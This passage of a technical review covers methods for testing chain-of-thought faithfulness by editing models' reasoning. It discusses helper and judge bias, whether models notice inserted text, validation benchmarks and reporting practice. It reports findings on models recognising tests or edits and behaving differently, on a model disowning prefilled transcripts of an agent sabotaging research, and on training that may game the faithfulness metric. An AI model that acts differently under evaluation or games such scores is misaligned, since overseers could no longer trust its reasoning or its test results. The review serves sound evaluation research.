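Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they didn't know enough to catch the rest. A copy of the target in a separate conversation is therefore a poor checker of edits that the target tends to get wrong.

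Placement and authorship can also have a combined effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated actions most leniently when they had just produced them in their own turn, while telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

### Judges that prefer their own text

If a copy of the target both writes and judges the edits, it may favour its own output, a tendency called *self-preference*. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that this tendency grows with a model's ability to recognise its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) instead attributed it to perplexity, reporting that judges favoured text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it.

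Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one.

Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error, because a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be bad at judging answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong one. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. On a reading test, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 33.5%,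 which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

An unrelated judge that isn't told which helper wrote each edit avoids most of this problem. Similarly, a perturbation test can show that a target reacts differently to its own edits only if it also includes equally good edits from another model.

### Crossing helpers and targets

A crossed design tests every target with every helper. Two targets, A and B, first reason about the same questions. A copy of each then inserts mistakes into both targets' chains, using the same prompt, steps and placement. The table gives invented rates of changed answers for two situations. In the first, A's copy writes more effective mistakes than B's. In the second, each target also reacts more to mistakes written by its own copy.

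| Target | Helper | Helper skill only | Helper skill and self-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy of A | 42% | 46% |
| A | Copy of B | 38% | 34% |
| B | Copy of A | 34% | 30% |
| B | Copy of B | 30% | 34% |

An evaluator who tested only target A would see more changed answers with edits by A's own copy in both situations, and might report a self-effect where there is none. With both targets, the evaluator can subtract the average for edits by the other model's copy from the average for edits by the target's own copy. This gives (42 + 30)/2 − (38 + 34)/2 = 0 when only skill differs, and (46 + 34)/2 − (34 + 30)/2 = 8 points with the self-effect. Statisticians call the second result an *interaction* because the effect of the helper depends on the target.

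The design also gives a fairer comparison of the targets. If each were tested only with its own copy, A would appear 12 points more sensitive than B in both situations. Averaged over both helpers, the difference is 8 points. The other 4 points arise because A's copy is a more skilled helper than B's.

With 500 edits for each combination, the margin of error on the self-effect would be about four points, so the evaluator could detect an effect of eight points. With 100 edits, it would be about nine points, which is too wide to be useful.

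The evaluator should estimate the helper's validity rate separately for each pairing of helper and target. A copy of the target may understand the target's notation better and so write more valid mistakes for it, which would look like a self-effect. Each helper also needs its own sham edits, and a third, unrelated helper shows whether both copies are unusual in some way.

An interaction, where a target changes its answer more often after its own copy's mistakes, could arise because the target shares the copy's blind spots or because the writing is familiar. To tell which, the evaluator can have each helper reword the other's mistakes without changing the errors. If target A still follows the errors its copy chose after B's copy has reworded them, shared blind spots are the more likely cause. If A instead follows whichever errors its own copy worded, the cause is probably the writing style.

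## Whether the target notices the edit

A target that notices an edit may respond to the fact that its reasoning was edited instead of to the content of the edit. In the light bulb problem, a target that normally builds on its own steps may suspect that someone inserted "6 × 24 = 124 bulbs" and solve the problem again, so the test understates how much the target relies on its reasoning. The target may also infer that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call recognising a test *evaluation awareness* and recognising inserted text *prefill awareness*.

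Sham edits don't correct for the target's suspicion. Suppose a target would follow 50% of inserted mistakes if it never suspected an edit, but it suspects 30% of them and rejects those. Its answer then changes in about 0.7 × 50% = 35% of cases. A sham edit contains nothing false, so the target keeps its answer whether or not it suspects an edit. Subtracting the sham rate therefore still leaves the estimate 15 points too low.

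### Asking the target about edits

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions), MMLU-Pro (a sample of 200) and the 2025 AIME (30 problems). There were six kinds of edit:

- inserting an irrelevant step
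- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the chain
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing all the reasoning given to the target
- replacing the chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem

In the detection tests, the researchers edited a random half of the chains, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. When the models weren't warned that edits were possible, they scored at chance and didn't comment on anything odd. The researchers tested models without a warning only on halved and replaced chains, then warned them in all later experiments.

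When warned, the models did only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so. This was true both when they judged a completed chain and when they received the first half of a chain, finished the reasoning and then gave a verdict. But the samples were small. With one run per question, the margin of error is about seven percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on AIME, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability.

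Napa and colleagues suggest that, while reasoning, models may be worse at following the instruction to look for edits. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* supports this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome" and complied only 5% of the time. However, Napa and colleagues took the verdict from the final output, so weaker compliance during reasoning would matter only if the models had failed to check for edits as they reasoned.

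The researchers also told the models what kind of edit they had made and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an inserted step, always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they located a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. In a separate detection test, a language model instead wrote a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, and accuracy fell below 50% for every target. Mistakes in a perturbation test are more like these relevant sentences than the rainforest one.

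An edit can be noticeable because it breaks a pattern in the reasoning. In one success, Kimi located a deletion because the reasoning skipped from option G to option I. In another, it located a paraphrase because the new step began "Option D suggests", while the steps for the other options all used a plainer "This means" pattern. Evaluators can check for such breaks before they run the test.

The models detected edits to their own reasoning about as well as edits to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting abnormal reasoning in general, not using knowledge of their own style. But this comparison used only two edits, the missing second half and the rainforest sentence, and a model can spot either without knowing its own style. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a target would recognise a paraphrase written by another model.

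Cywiński and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in an informal study, *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* (2025). As Napa and colleagues summarise it, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on mathematics problems, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions. Inserted mistakes are meant to affect the answer, so targets may notice them more often than paraphrases.

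### Reacting without reporting

A target can react to an edit without reporting it. For example, expressions of doubt followed most edits in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* An evaluator who only asks targets whether they noticed anything will miss such reactions.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured reporting and reacting separately in eight models. They asked for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and let the model continue. *Resistance* means that the model didn't end up choosing the option the text argued for. *Detection* means that, when asked afterwards, it said that some of the text was not its own. The table gives results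 for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted it in 48.6% of runs, and it didn't report an insertion in about half of those runs. Across all the models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

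A model may resist inserted text because it disagrees with the content, so resistance doesn't prove that the model suspected an edit. When Wang and colleagues used questions about ethics and AI alignment, Opus 4.5's resistance to text inserted in its reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake, for instance by saying that it had been "overthinking".

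A copy of the target wrote the original inserted text. When another model reworded it, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5, sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but didn't change for Gemini 3 Flash. Overall, resistance to the text barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who use an unrelated helper model, since targets that could recognise its wording were about as likely to follow it. But the study tested casual preferences, and a target may treat a suspicious calculation differently.

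Research on models' internal activity suggests why a model's reports of an edit can differ from its reactions to it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured *entropy*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word or piece of a word. They gave five open-weight chat models their own and one another's answers to 20 prompts, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. In another experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and prefilled its answer with "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the prompt asked about haggis. The same happened with all seven other topics.

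Llama could also report such prefills when asked. It usually stopped doing so when G. and Lindsey replaced its stored representation of the general prompt with that of the haggis prompt, so that the prefill matched what the model seemed to have been asked. They had earlier identified the part of the model's activity that tracks how surprising a text is and affects entropy. Changing only this part did not change the reports, while changing everything else had the same effect as the full replacement. The report and the rise in entropy therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, so a target that reports nothing may still have become less certain.

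Higher entropy can also add noise to a perturbation test. A less certain target varies more from run to run, so its answer may change by chance more often after an edit in unfamiliar wording than in the unedited runs that set the noise floor. Sham edits by the same helper capture this effect. Its size in long chains of thought is unclear because G. and Lindsey used short prompts and older models.

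### What a warning changes

Warning the target makes it easier to study detection but changes how the target uses its reasoning. Wang and colleagues told Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text into the conversation, and that it should refuse to be steered by content that wasn't its own. Resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text was. Even in unedited conversations, the share of runs scored as resistance rose from 1% to 12% when the warning was about an earlier turn. A perturbation test with this warning would make the target seem much less dependent on its reasoning than it normally is.

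A warning can also tell the target to trust the edited text. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a structure, such as a grading checklist, before giving an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven checklist items as true and gave a student's chemistry answer a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false and prefilled the edited checklist, the model changed the grade to 6. They made the edits by fixed rules, without a helper model.

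The researchers compared a standard prompt with two that mentioned possible edits. The milder one told the model to prefer the structure if it conflicted with the original question. The stronger one called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and said the model would be judged only on whether it complied.

Somov and colleagues' main score is the share of items on which the answer matched the structure both before and after the edit. A prompt can raise this score just by making the model more consistent before the edit. Dividing the score by the share of items that matched before the edit removes this effect, and gives the share of those items on which the model then followed the edit:

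| Target and task | Score: standard prompt | Score: strongest prompt | Edits followed: standard prompt | Edits followed: strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, chemistry grading | 52% | 63% | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 8B, fact-checking | 31% | 21% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen-3 8B, checking tables | 19% | 19% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen-3 8B, tracing code | 30% | 30% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, chemistry grading | 27% | 17% | 77% | 61% |
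| Llama-3.1 8B, fact-checking | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, checking tables | 17% | 9% | 85% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, tracing code | 22% | 25% | 69% | 76% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that stronger instructions don't reliably make models follow edits, and the adjusted figures support this. They also show that Qwen's 11-point gain in chemistry came almost entirely from greater consistency before the edit. Llama followed edits more often on two tasks and less often on the other two. The study covers only two small models, so larger ones might follow such instructions more reliably.

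Even if the instructions had worked, the score would have measured obedience to the prompt. A target that follows an edited step because the prompt calls it the ultimate truth might ignore the same step in ordinary use. Evaluators should therefore measure sensitivity to edits without warning the target, and test in separate runs whether it detects them. The detection runs should also include unedited chains.

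The detection rate also depends on how the target is questioned. When Wang and colleagues inserted text into Opus 4.5's reasoning, letting the model think before its verdict raised their measure of accuracy from 72% to 96%. Asking a question that didn't mention tampering lowered it. In another test, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies and asked it to continue the conversation. Of the 14 models tested, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pointed out the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did. A high detection rate under questioning therefore doesn't mean that the target noticed the edit during the perturbation test.

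### Closed models and conspicuous edits

Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be the best at detecting edits, but couldn't test them because their developers don't let outside users prefill the reasoning. Wang and colleagues worked around this by opening a block labelled as thinking in the model's visible answer, but such a block isn't equivalent to hidden reasoning. When Opus 4.5 gave reasons for thinking a block had been inserted, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible label.

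The label may not be the whole explanation, because the printed examples of Opus 4.5's untouched responses contain it too, and the model flagged none of its untouched responses in the main test. The model's explanations may also be unfaithful. Either way, the 34% detection rate doesn't measure how often Opus 4.5 would notice an edit to its hidden reasoning. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

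Awareness of prefills could also distort safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to misbehave, for example by sabotaging research, and checked whether they would continue. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 said that the earlier messages weren't its own. A model might refuse to continue for that reason, yet persist with misbehaviour it had started itself. The researchers had no comparable transcripts of misbehaviour by the models themselves, so they couldn't measure how often a model would disown messages it had written.

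Evaluators can make edits harder to notice. Even a copy of the target writes differently when asked to argue for a given position, and Opus 4.5 often detected such text. When Wang and colleagues first showed the copy five of the target's ordinary responses, detection fell from 34% to 6% for text inserted in the reasoning, and from 35% to zero for text inserted at the start of the answer. Resampling a step in place, as in *Thought Branches*, should also help.

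Evaluation software can also reveal an edit. When Wang and colleagues reloaded saved conversations, their software added tags to messages by GPT-5.2. The tags appeared in the raw text sent to the model but not in the transcripts the researchers read. Removing them changed Opus 4.5's verdicts on ordinary chats by 24 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore inspect the raw text of both edited and unedited runs.

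A low detection rate applies only to edits like those tested. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of inserted texts rewritten in capital letters with exclamation marks, but 95.7% of those rewritten in the cute misspellings of internet slang. An evaluator who changes the helper model or its prompt needs to measure the detection rate again.

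## Testing the measure and reporting it

Even if every edit is valid and the target notices none of them, the score may not track faithfulness. To check this, evaluators need cases where they already know which of two explanations is more faithful.

### Explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the facts stored in a model. Suppose the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. They give one copy of the model the false fact that she is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, an explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful and one that calls her a lawyer is not, so a good metric should score the researcher explanation higher.

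The share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its *causal diagnosticity*:

D = (1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ

where N is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is 1 if the faithful explanation of pair i scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and 0.5 if the scores are equal. Random scores would give a D of about 0.5.

The benchmark has four tasks. One is fact-checking. Another is counting the fruit in a list of objects, after an edit has turned a countertop into a fruit and a grape into furniture. A third requires several facts, such as how many children each of two actors has, and the fourth uses analogies between cities and countries. With two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the four tasks give eight measurements for each metric. The metrics included the four tests from 2023, mostly scored by how much the probability of the answer changed.

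The main conclusion changed between two versions of the paper. In the first, which Zaman and Srivastava released in February 2025, no metric beat 0.5 across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing did best, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight measurements. In the version published that November, the filler-token test beat 0.5 in all eight, and paraphrasing ranked last of the four tests. The table shows the first and the published scores, without the analogy task, where the knowledge edits were unreliable:

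| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several facts, Qwen | Several facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.824 → 0.828 | 0.280 → 0.893 | 0.432 → 0.630 | 0.266 → 0.843 | 0.515 → 0.682 | 0.470 → 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.752 → 0.756 | 0.416 → 0.838 | 0.468 → 0.566 | 0.286 → 0.724 | 0.490 → 0.468 | 0.465 → 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 → 0.534 | 0.405 → 0.427 | 0.579 → 0.614 | 0.417 → 0.579 | 0.440 → 0.542 | 0.550 → 0.402 |
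| Paraphrasing | 0.561 → 0.556 | 0.563 → 0.525 | 0.609 → 0.425 | 0.581 → 0.385 | 0.510 → 0.448 | 0.535 → 0.525 |

The scoring had changed in two ways. The first version counted ties as failures and measured any change in the answer's probability, up or down. The published version counts a tie as half and, for every test except paraphrasing, treats only a fall in probability as evidence of faithfulness. Counting ties as half could have raised Gemma's 0.280 to 0.64 at most, so the direction of the probability change must matter a great deal.

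For example, suppose the target model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the faithful explanation, 0.70 after the unfaithful one and 0.90 after a row of dots. Replacing the faithful explanation with dots lowers the probability by 0.05, and replacing the unfaithful one raises it by 0.20. A metric that ignores direction therefore ranks the unfaithful explanation higher, while a metric that counts only decreases correctly ranks the faithful one higher.

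The same example suggests a simple reason for the filler-token test's success. Both explanations become almost the same row of dots, so the 0.90 cancels out and the test only compares 0.95 with 0.70. Recording the answer's probability after each explanation, without dots, would rank most pairs the same way. The benchmark therefore shows that the target is more confident after an explanation that fits its edited knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that filler tokens can measure how far a target relies on its own long chain of reasoning.

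Continuous scores, which are based on probabilities, did better than yes-or-no scores in 12 of 16 comparisons on Qwen. For filler tokens on the fact-checking task, the yes-or-no version scored 0.500 and the continuous version 0.828. Yes-or-no scores usually tie because both explanations in a pair get the same result. The first version of the paper counted ties as failures, which gave the yes-or-no version 0.008 instead of 0.500 and made the advantage of continuous scores look far larger than it was.

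### Objections to the benchmark

One objection is that the target models were small. Under the original scoring, Zaman and Srivastava also tested Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size. On the counting task, the paraphrasing score rose from 0.741 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.936 for the largest, while the filler-token score fell from 0.330 to 0.084. An evaluator therefore can't assume a metric's ranking on small models will hold for large ones.

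The explanations were also artificial. Most were a sentence or two long, and the researchers made sure they mentioned the edited fact. When the researchers repeated the test with explanations that Qwen wrote, the scores were generally lower, though not significantly. However, Qwen's explanations for the analogy and counting tasks often did not reflect the edits, so it is uncertain whether those explanations were faithful.

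The benchmark also depends on the knowledge edits working. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's knowledge by stating the new fact in its prompt. They checked whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the unfaithful one. It was for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, and they call the analogy results unreliable. Even a good result on this check is weak evidence that an edit worked, because a sentence that repeats the prompt is predictable whether or not the model uses the fact to answer. Editing the model's weights instead worked better for analogies and counting but much worse for fact-checking.

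The helper may also explain some of the low scores. According to the first version, Llama-3.2-3B wrote the mistakes and paraphrases. The prompt for mistakes asked it to replace one word with an opposite so that the text "makes no sense anymore", which encourages blatant errors that a target is likely to reject. The scores for adding mistakes therefore reflect this helper and prompt as well as the test. Evaluators could run their own helpers through the benchmark and compare the results. The several-facts task has 200 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.07, so a helper that scored 0.55 might be no better than chance.

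Each pair consists of two explanations for the same target and question. A metric could rank every pair correctly and still give misleading comparisons between targets, for instance if one target is generally more confident.

### Scores that follow accuracy

A faithfulness score may largely duplicate a simpler measure, such as accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), Bentham, Stringham and Marasović counted how often models gave the same answer with and without reasoning, then adjusted for each model's preference for particular answer letters. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in the adjusted score, with more accurate models scoring as less faithful.

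Part of this correlation is arithmetical. A target that answers 95% of questions correctly with its reasoning and 95% without it must give the same answer on at least 90% of them, however it reaches those answers. More capable models may also actually depend less on written reasoning for a given set of questions, so the correlation doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Still, any reported difference between two targets should come with a comparison of their accuracy, ideally on questions that they find equally hard without reasoning.

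### Judges that disagree

A script can tell whether a multiple-choice answer changed, but deciding whether an edit was valid, or whether the target openly corrected it, usually takes a judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how far the choice of judge can move a result. The study tests hint acknowledgement and doesn't edit any reasoning. Twelve open-weight models had changed their answers to match a misleading hint, which produced 10,276 traces, and three classifiers decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

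| Classifier | All hints | Sycophancy hints | Grader hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 79.8% |
| Text patterns, then a vote by three models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 77.7% |

The classifiers disagreed most about sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, such as a professor's. Of these 2,034 traces, 883 were counted as faithful only by the second classifier and two only by Sonnet. The second classifier's patterns match any mention of the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the second classifier and seventh with Sonnet.

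Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn against relying on hint tests alone, because reasoning that never mentions a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. They recommend also using tests that corrupt the reasoning. But the results of those tests depend on the helper validity rate, which can vary with the judge. Suppose a target changes its answer after 35% of all edits and 5% of failed ones. If two judges differed over validity as much as Young's classifiers did over hints, one might put the validity rate at 82.6% and the other at 69.7%. Correcting for failed edits would then give a sensitivity of 0.41 with the first rate and 0.48 with the second.

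### Judges that share the helper's errors

A helper that judges its own edits can repeat its mistakes. If it misclassifies a true statement as false, it may insert that statement as an error, and a copy of the helper will then confirm that it is one. Suppose 80 of 100 edits are valid and each judge accepts all 80. An unrelated judge might also accept four of the 20 failed edits, giving a validity rate of 84%, while a copy of the helper might accept 14 of them, giving 94%. Running the copy again would give much the same figure, so consistent results would not show that the rate is accurate.

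The problem can also affect measurements of style. In the study of nine reasoning models, von Recum and colleagues used the same model to write the paraphrases and to count expressions of doubt. If that model doesn't detect a form of hedging, its paraphrases could remove the hedging without changing the count.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, avoided self-verification by having GPT-5.5 check samples of reasoning that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written as training data. GPT-5.5 reached the intended answer from at least 99% of the reasoning chains in each sample. Two unrelated models can still share misconceptions, so people also need to check some of the edits, including ones that the judge model accepted.

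### Checks without a written edit

*Activation patching* changes a model's internal activity instead of its text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (*When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, 2026) ran a model on the same question with and without written reasoning. They then repeated the run with reasoning, but replaced the activity at the reasoning's positions with activity from the run without it. If the model had been using its reasoning, this should make the answer less probable.

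Replacing any activity can disturb a model, so they also did this at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Let R be the fall in the answer's log-probability after patching the reasoning, and C the fall after patching the random positions. Their score is:

influence = (R − C) / (R + C), or 0 if C is at least as large as R

If R is 3 and C is 1, the score is 0.5. If both are 3, the score is 0, even though patching the reasoning had a large effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues generally interpret a score near zero as a sign that the answer bypasses the reasoning, but it can also mean that patching disrupts the model wherever it is applied.

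In the paper's main pilot, four of eight questions scored 0, and two of those four also had large falls at the random positions. Averaging over a model's layers can also hide an effect, as with one arithmetic question that averaged only 0.08 but reached 1.0 in some layers. The target model had only half a billion parameters, and the paper's text gives the maximum average as 0.375 while its table gives 0.564, so the pilot's method is more useful than its numbers.

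Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, favour a patching test partly because it avoids the unfamiliar inputs that can distort other tests. Patching also removes the helper's wording as a source of error. But combining activity from two runs can put the model in a state that no ordinary input would produce, which is a problem similar to unfamiliar inputs. Outside evaluators also can't use the method on most commercial models, because it requires access to the model's internals.

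In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek and colleagues change a model's weights by training it to unlearn the information in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on knowledge that the step expresses, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used the step when it read it. For example, a model might know that 6 × 24 = 144 and still copy a wrong product from its reasoning.

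Unlearning can also remove too little or too much. Training a model to forget one multiplication may damage its arithmetic in general, and the answer would change because of that damage rather than the loss of the step. An evaluator can check for such damage by testing the altered model on related questions that don't need the forgotten step. If a written edit, a patching test and unlearning all agreed, that would be stronger evidence than any one of them alone, because each method has different faults.

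### When the score becomes a training target

Some researchers train models to score higher on perturbation tests. If the training uses a particular helper's edits, the target could learn to respond to patterns in those edits without relying more on its own reasoning.

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary et al., 2025) replaced each step of a target model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject. The target itself reworded the fact in the style of the original step, then continued from it. The score was the fall in the log-probability of the original answer, so a score of 1 means the answer became about 2.7 times less likely. *LIFT* trained the target on continuations that scored between 0.5 and 8. Those below 0.5 typically ignored or corrected the inserted fact, and those above 8 were typically incoherent.

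This selection removes many cases in which the model repaired its reasoning, so the trained model may score higher because it has become easier to mislead. When the researchers gave correct final answers no weight in training, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14 on GSM8K word problems but solved only 39% of them. With their normal weighting, it scored 1.33 and solved 87%.

With the normal weighting, scores rose for all three models on all three test sets. Swaroop and colleagues checked for circularity with two other measures. One keeps the later steps in place after the edit, but it uses the same reworded facts, so a higher score could still reflect a habit learned from them. The other, a truncation measure, deletes a step and everything after it. Scores on it also rose in all nine comparisons, and the style of the inserted facts can't explain this because truncation inserts none. But in seven of the nine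 comparisons, the relative gain was larger on the measure used in training. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, that measure rose from 0.07 to 0.72, while the truncation measure rose from 0.21 to 0.64. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the edits, although relative gains also depend on the starting level.

Wang and colleagues trained models on chains by DeepSeek-V3.2 that argue for a wrong answer, and rewarded the models for giving that answer. They combined this with a mask that stops the model from looking directly at the question while it answers. One of their four test scores is the share of answers that change when DeepSeek's wrong chain replaces the target's own. DeepSeek wrote these test chains from the same prompt as the training chains. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on ARC Easy:

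| Version | Answer changed by a wrong chain | Answer changed by dots | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 54.2% | 0.021 |
| Training only | 99.2% | 4.4% | 0.034 |
| Mask only | 97.0% | 56.3% | 0.210 |
| Training and mask | 98.6% | 59.0% | 0.286 |

Across three models and four datasets, training alone raised the wrong-chain score in all 12 combinations but lowered the filler-token score in eight. If training had made the models depend more on reasoning in general, both scores should have risen. The drop in the table may have another explanation, though. The original Qwen3-8B almost always gave the same answer from a truncated chain, so the dots themselves may have disrupted its answers, and training may have removed that effect.

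The mask makes the answer depend more on the reasoning, but it also raises the other two scores almost automatically, because a model without access to the question has little left but the answer options when dots replace its reasoning. The results with the mask don't show how faithful the model would be without it.

Neither paper tests its trained models with edits from a second helper. LIFT's truncation measure and CASE's filler-token and early-answering scores need no helper, so they provide a partial check. *CASE* also tests models on datasets they weren't trained on, but DeepSeek again writes the wrong chains. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is, and recommend independent validation in safety-critical settings.

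A direct test would be to train the target with one helper and evaluate it with another whose edits are equally valid. Suppose training raises the rate of changed answers from 40% to 80% after the first helper's edits, but only from 40% to 50% after the second's. Then 10 of the 40 percentage points carry over to the second helper. Comparing the target's responses to sham edits before and after training would show whether it has learned to react to any edit. Evaluators should also test whether the target still corrects its own mistakes.

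### What to report

The margin of error has to allow for several edits to the same question. Suppose an evaluator makes ten edits to each of 100 questions and 40% of the answers change. Treating these as 1,000 independent results gives a margin of three percentage points. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results carry as much information as about 182 independent ones, and the margin is seven points. Resampling whole questions instead of single edits accounts for this correlation.

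A report on a perturbation test should state:

- **Helper and prompt:** the exact model version, the full prompt and the sampling settings, with the same details for any judge.
- **Access to the question:** whether the helper saw the question, the answer options or the correct answer.
- **Validity rate by target:** the rate for each target, how many edits people checked, and what counted as valid.
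- **Discarded edits:** how many the evaluator removed for each target, why, and how the remaining questions differ from the original set.
- **Controls:** how often answers changed with no edit and after sham edits, and the target's accuracy from the question alone.
- **A second helper:** the same scores with edits by an unrelated model, even if only on a subset of the questions.
- **Uncertainty:** confidence intervals for both raw and corrected scores, and the scoring rule, including how it treats ties and rises in probability.
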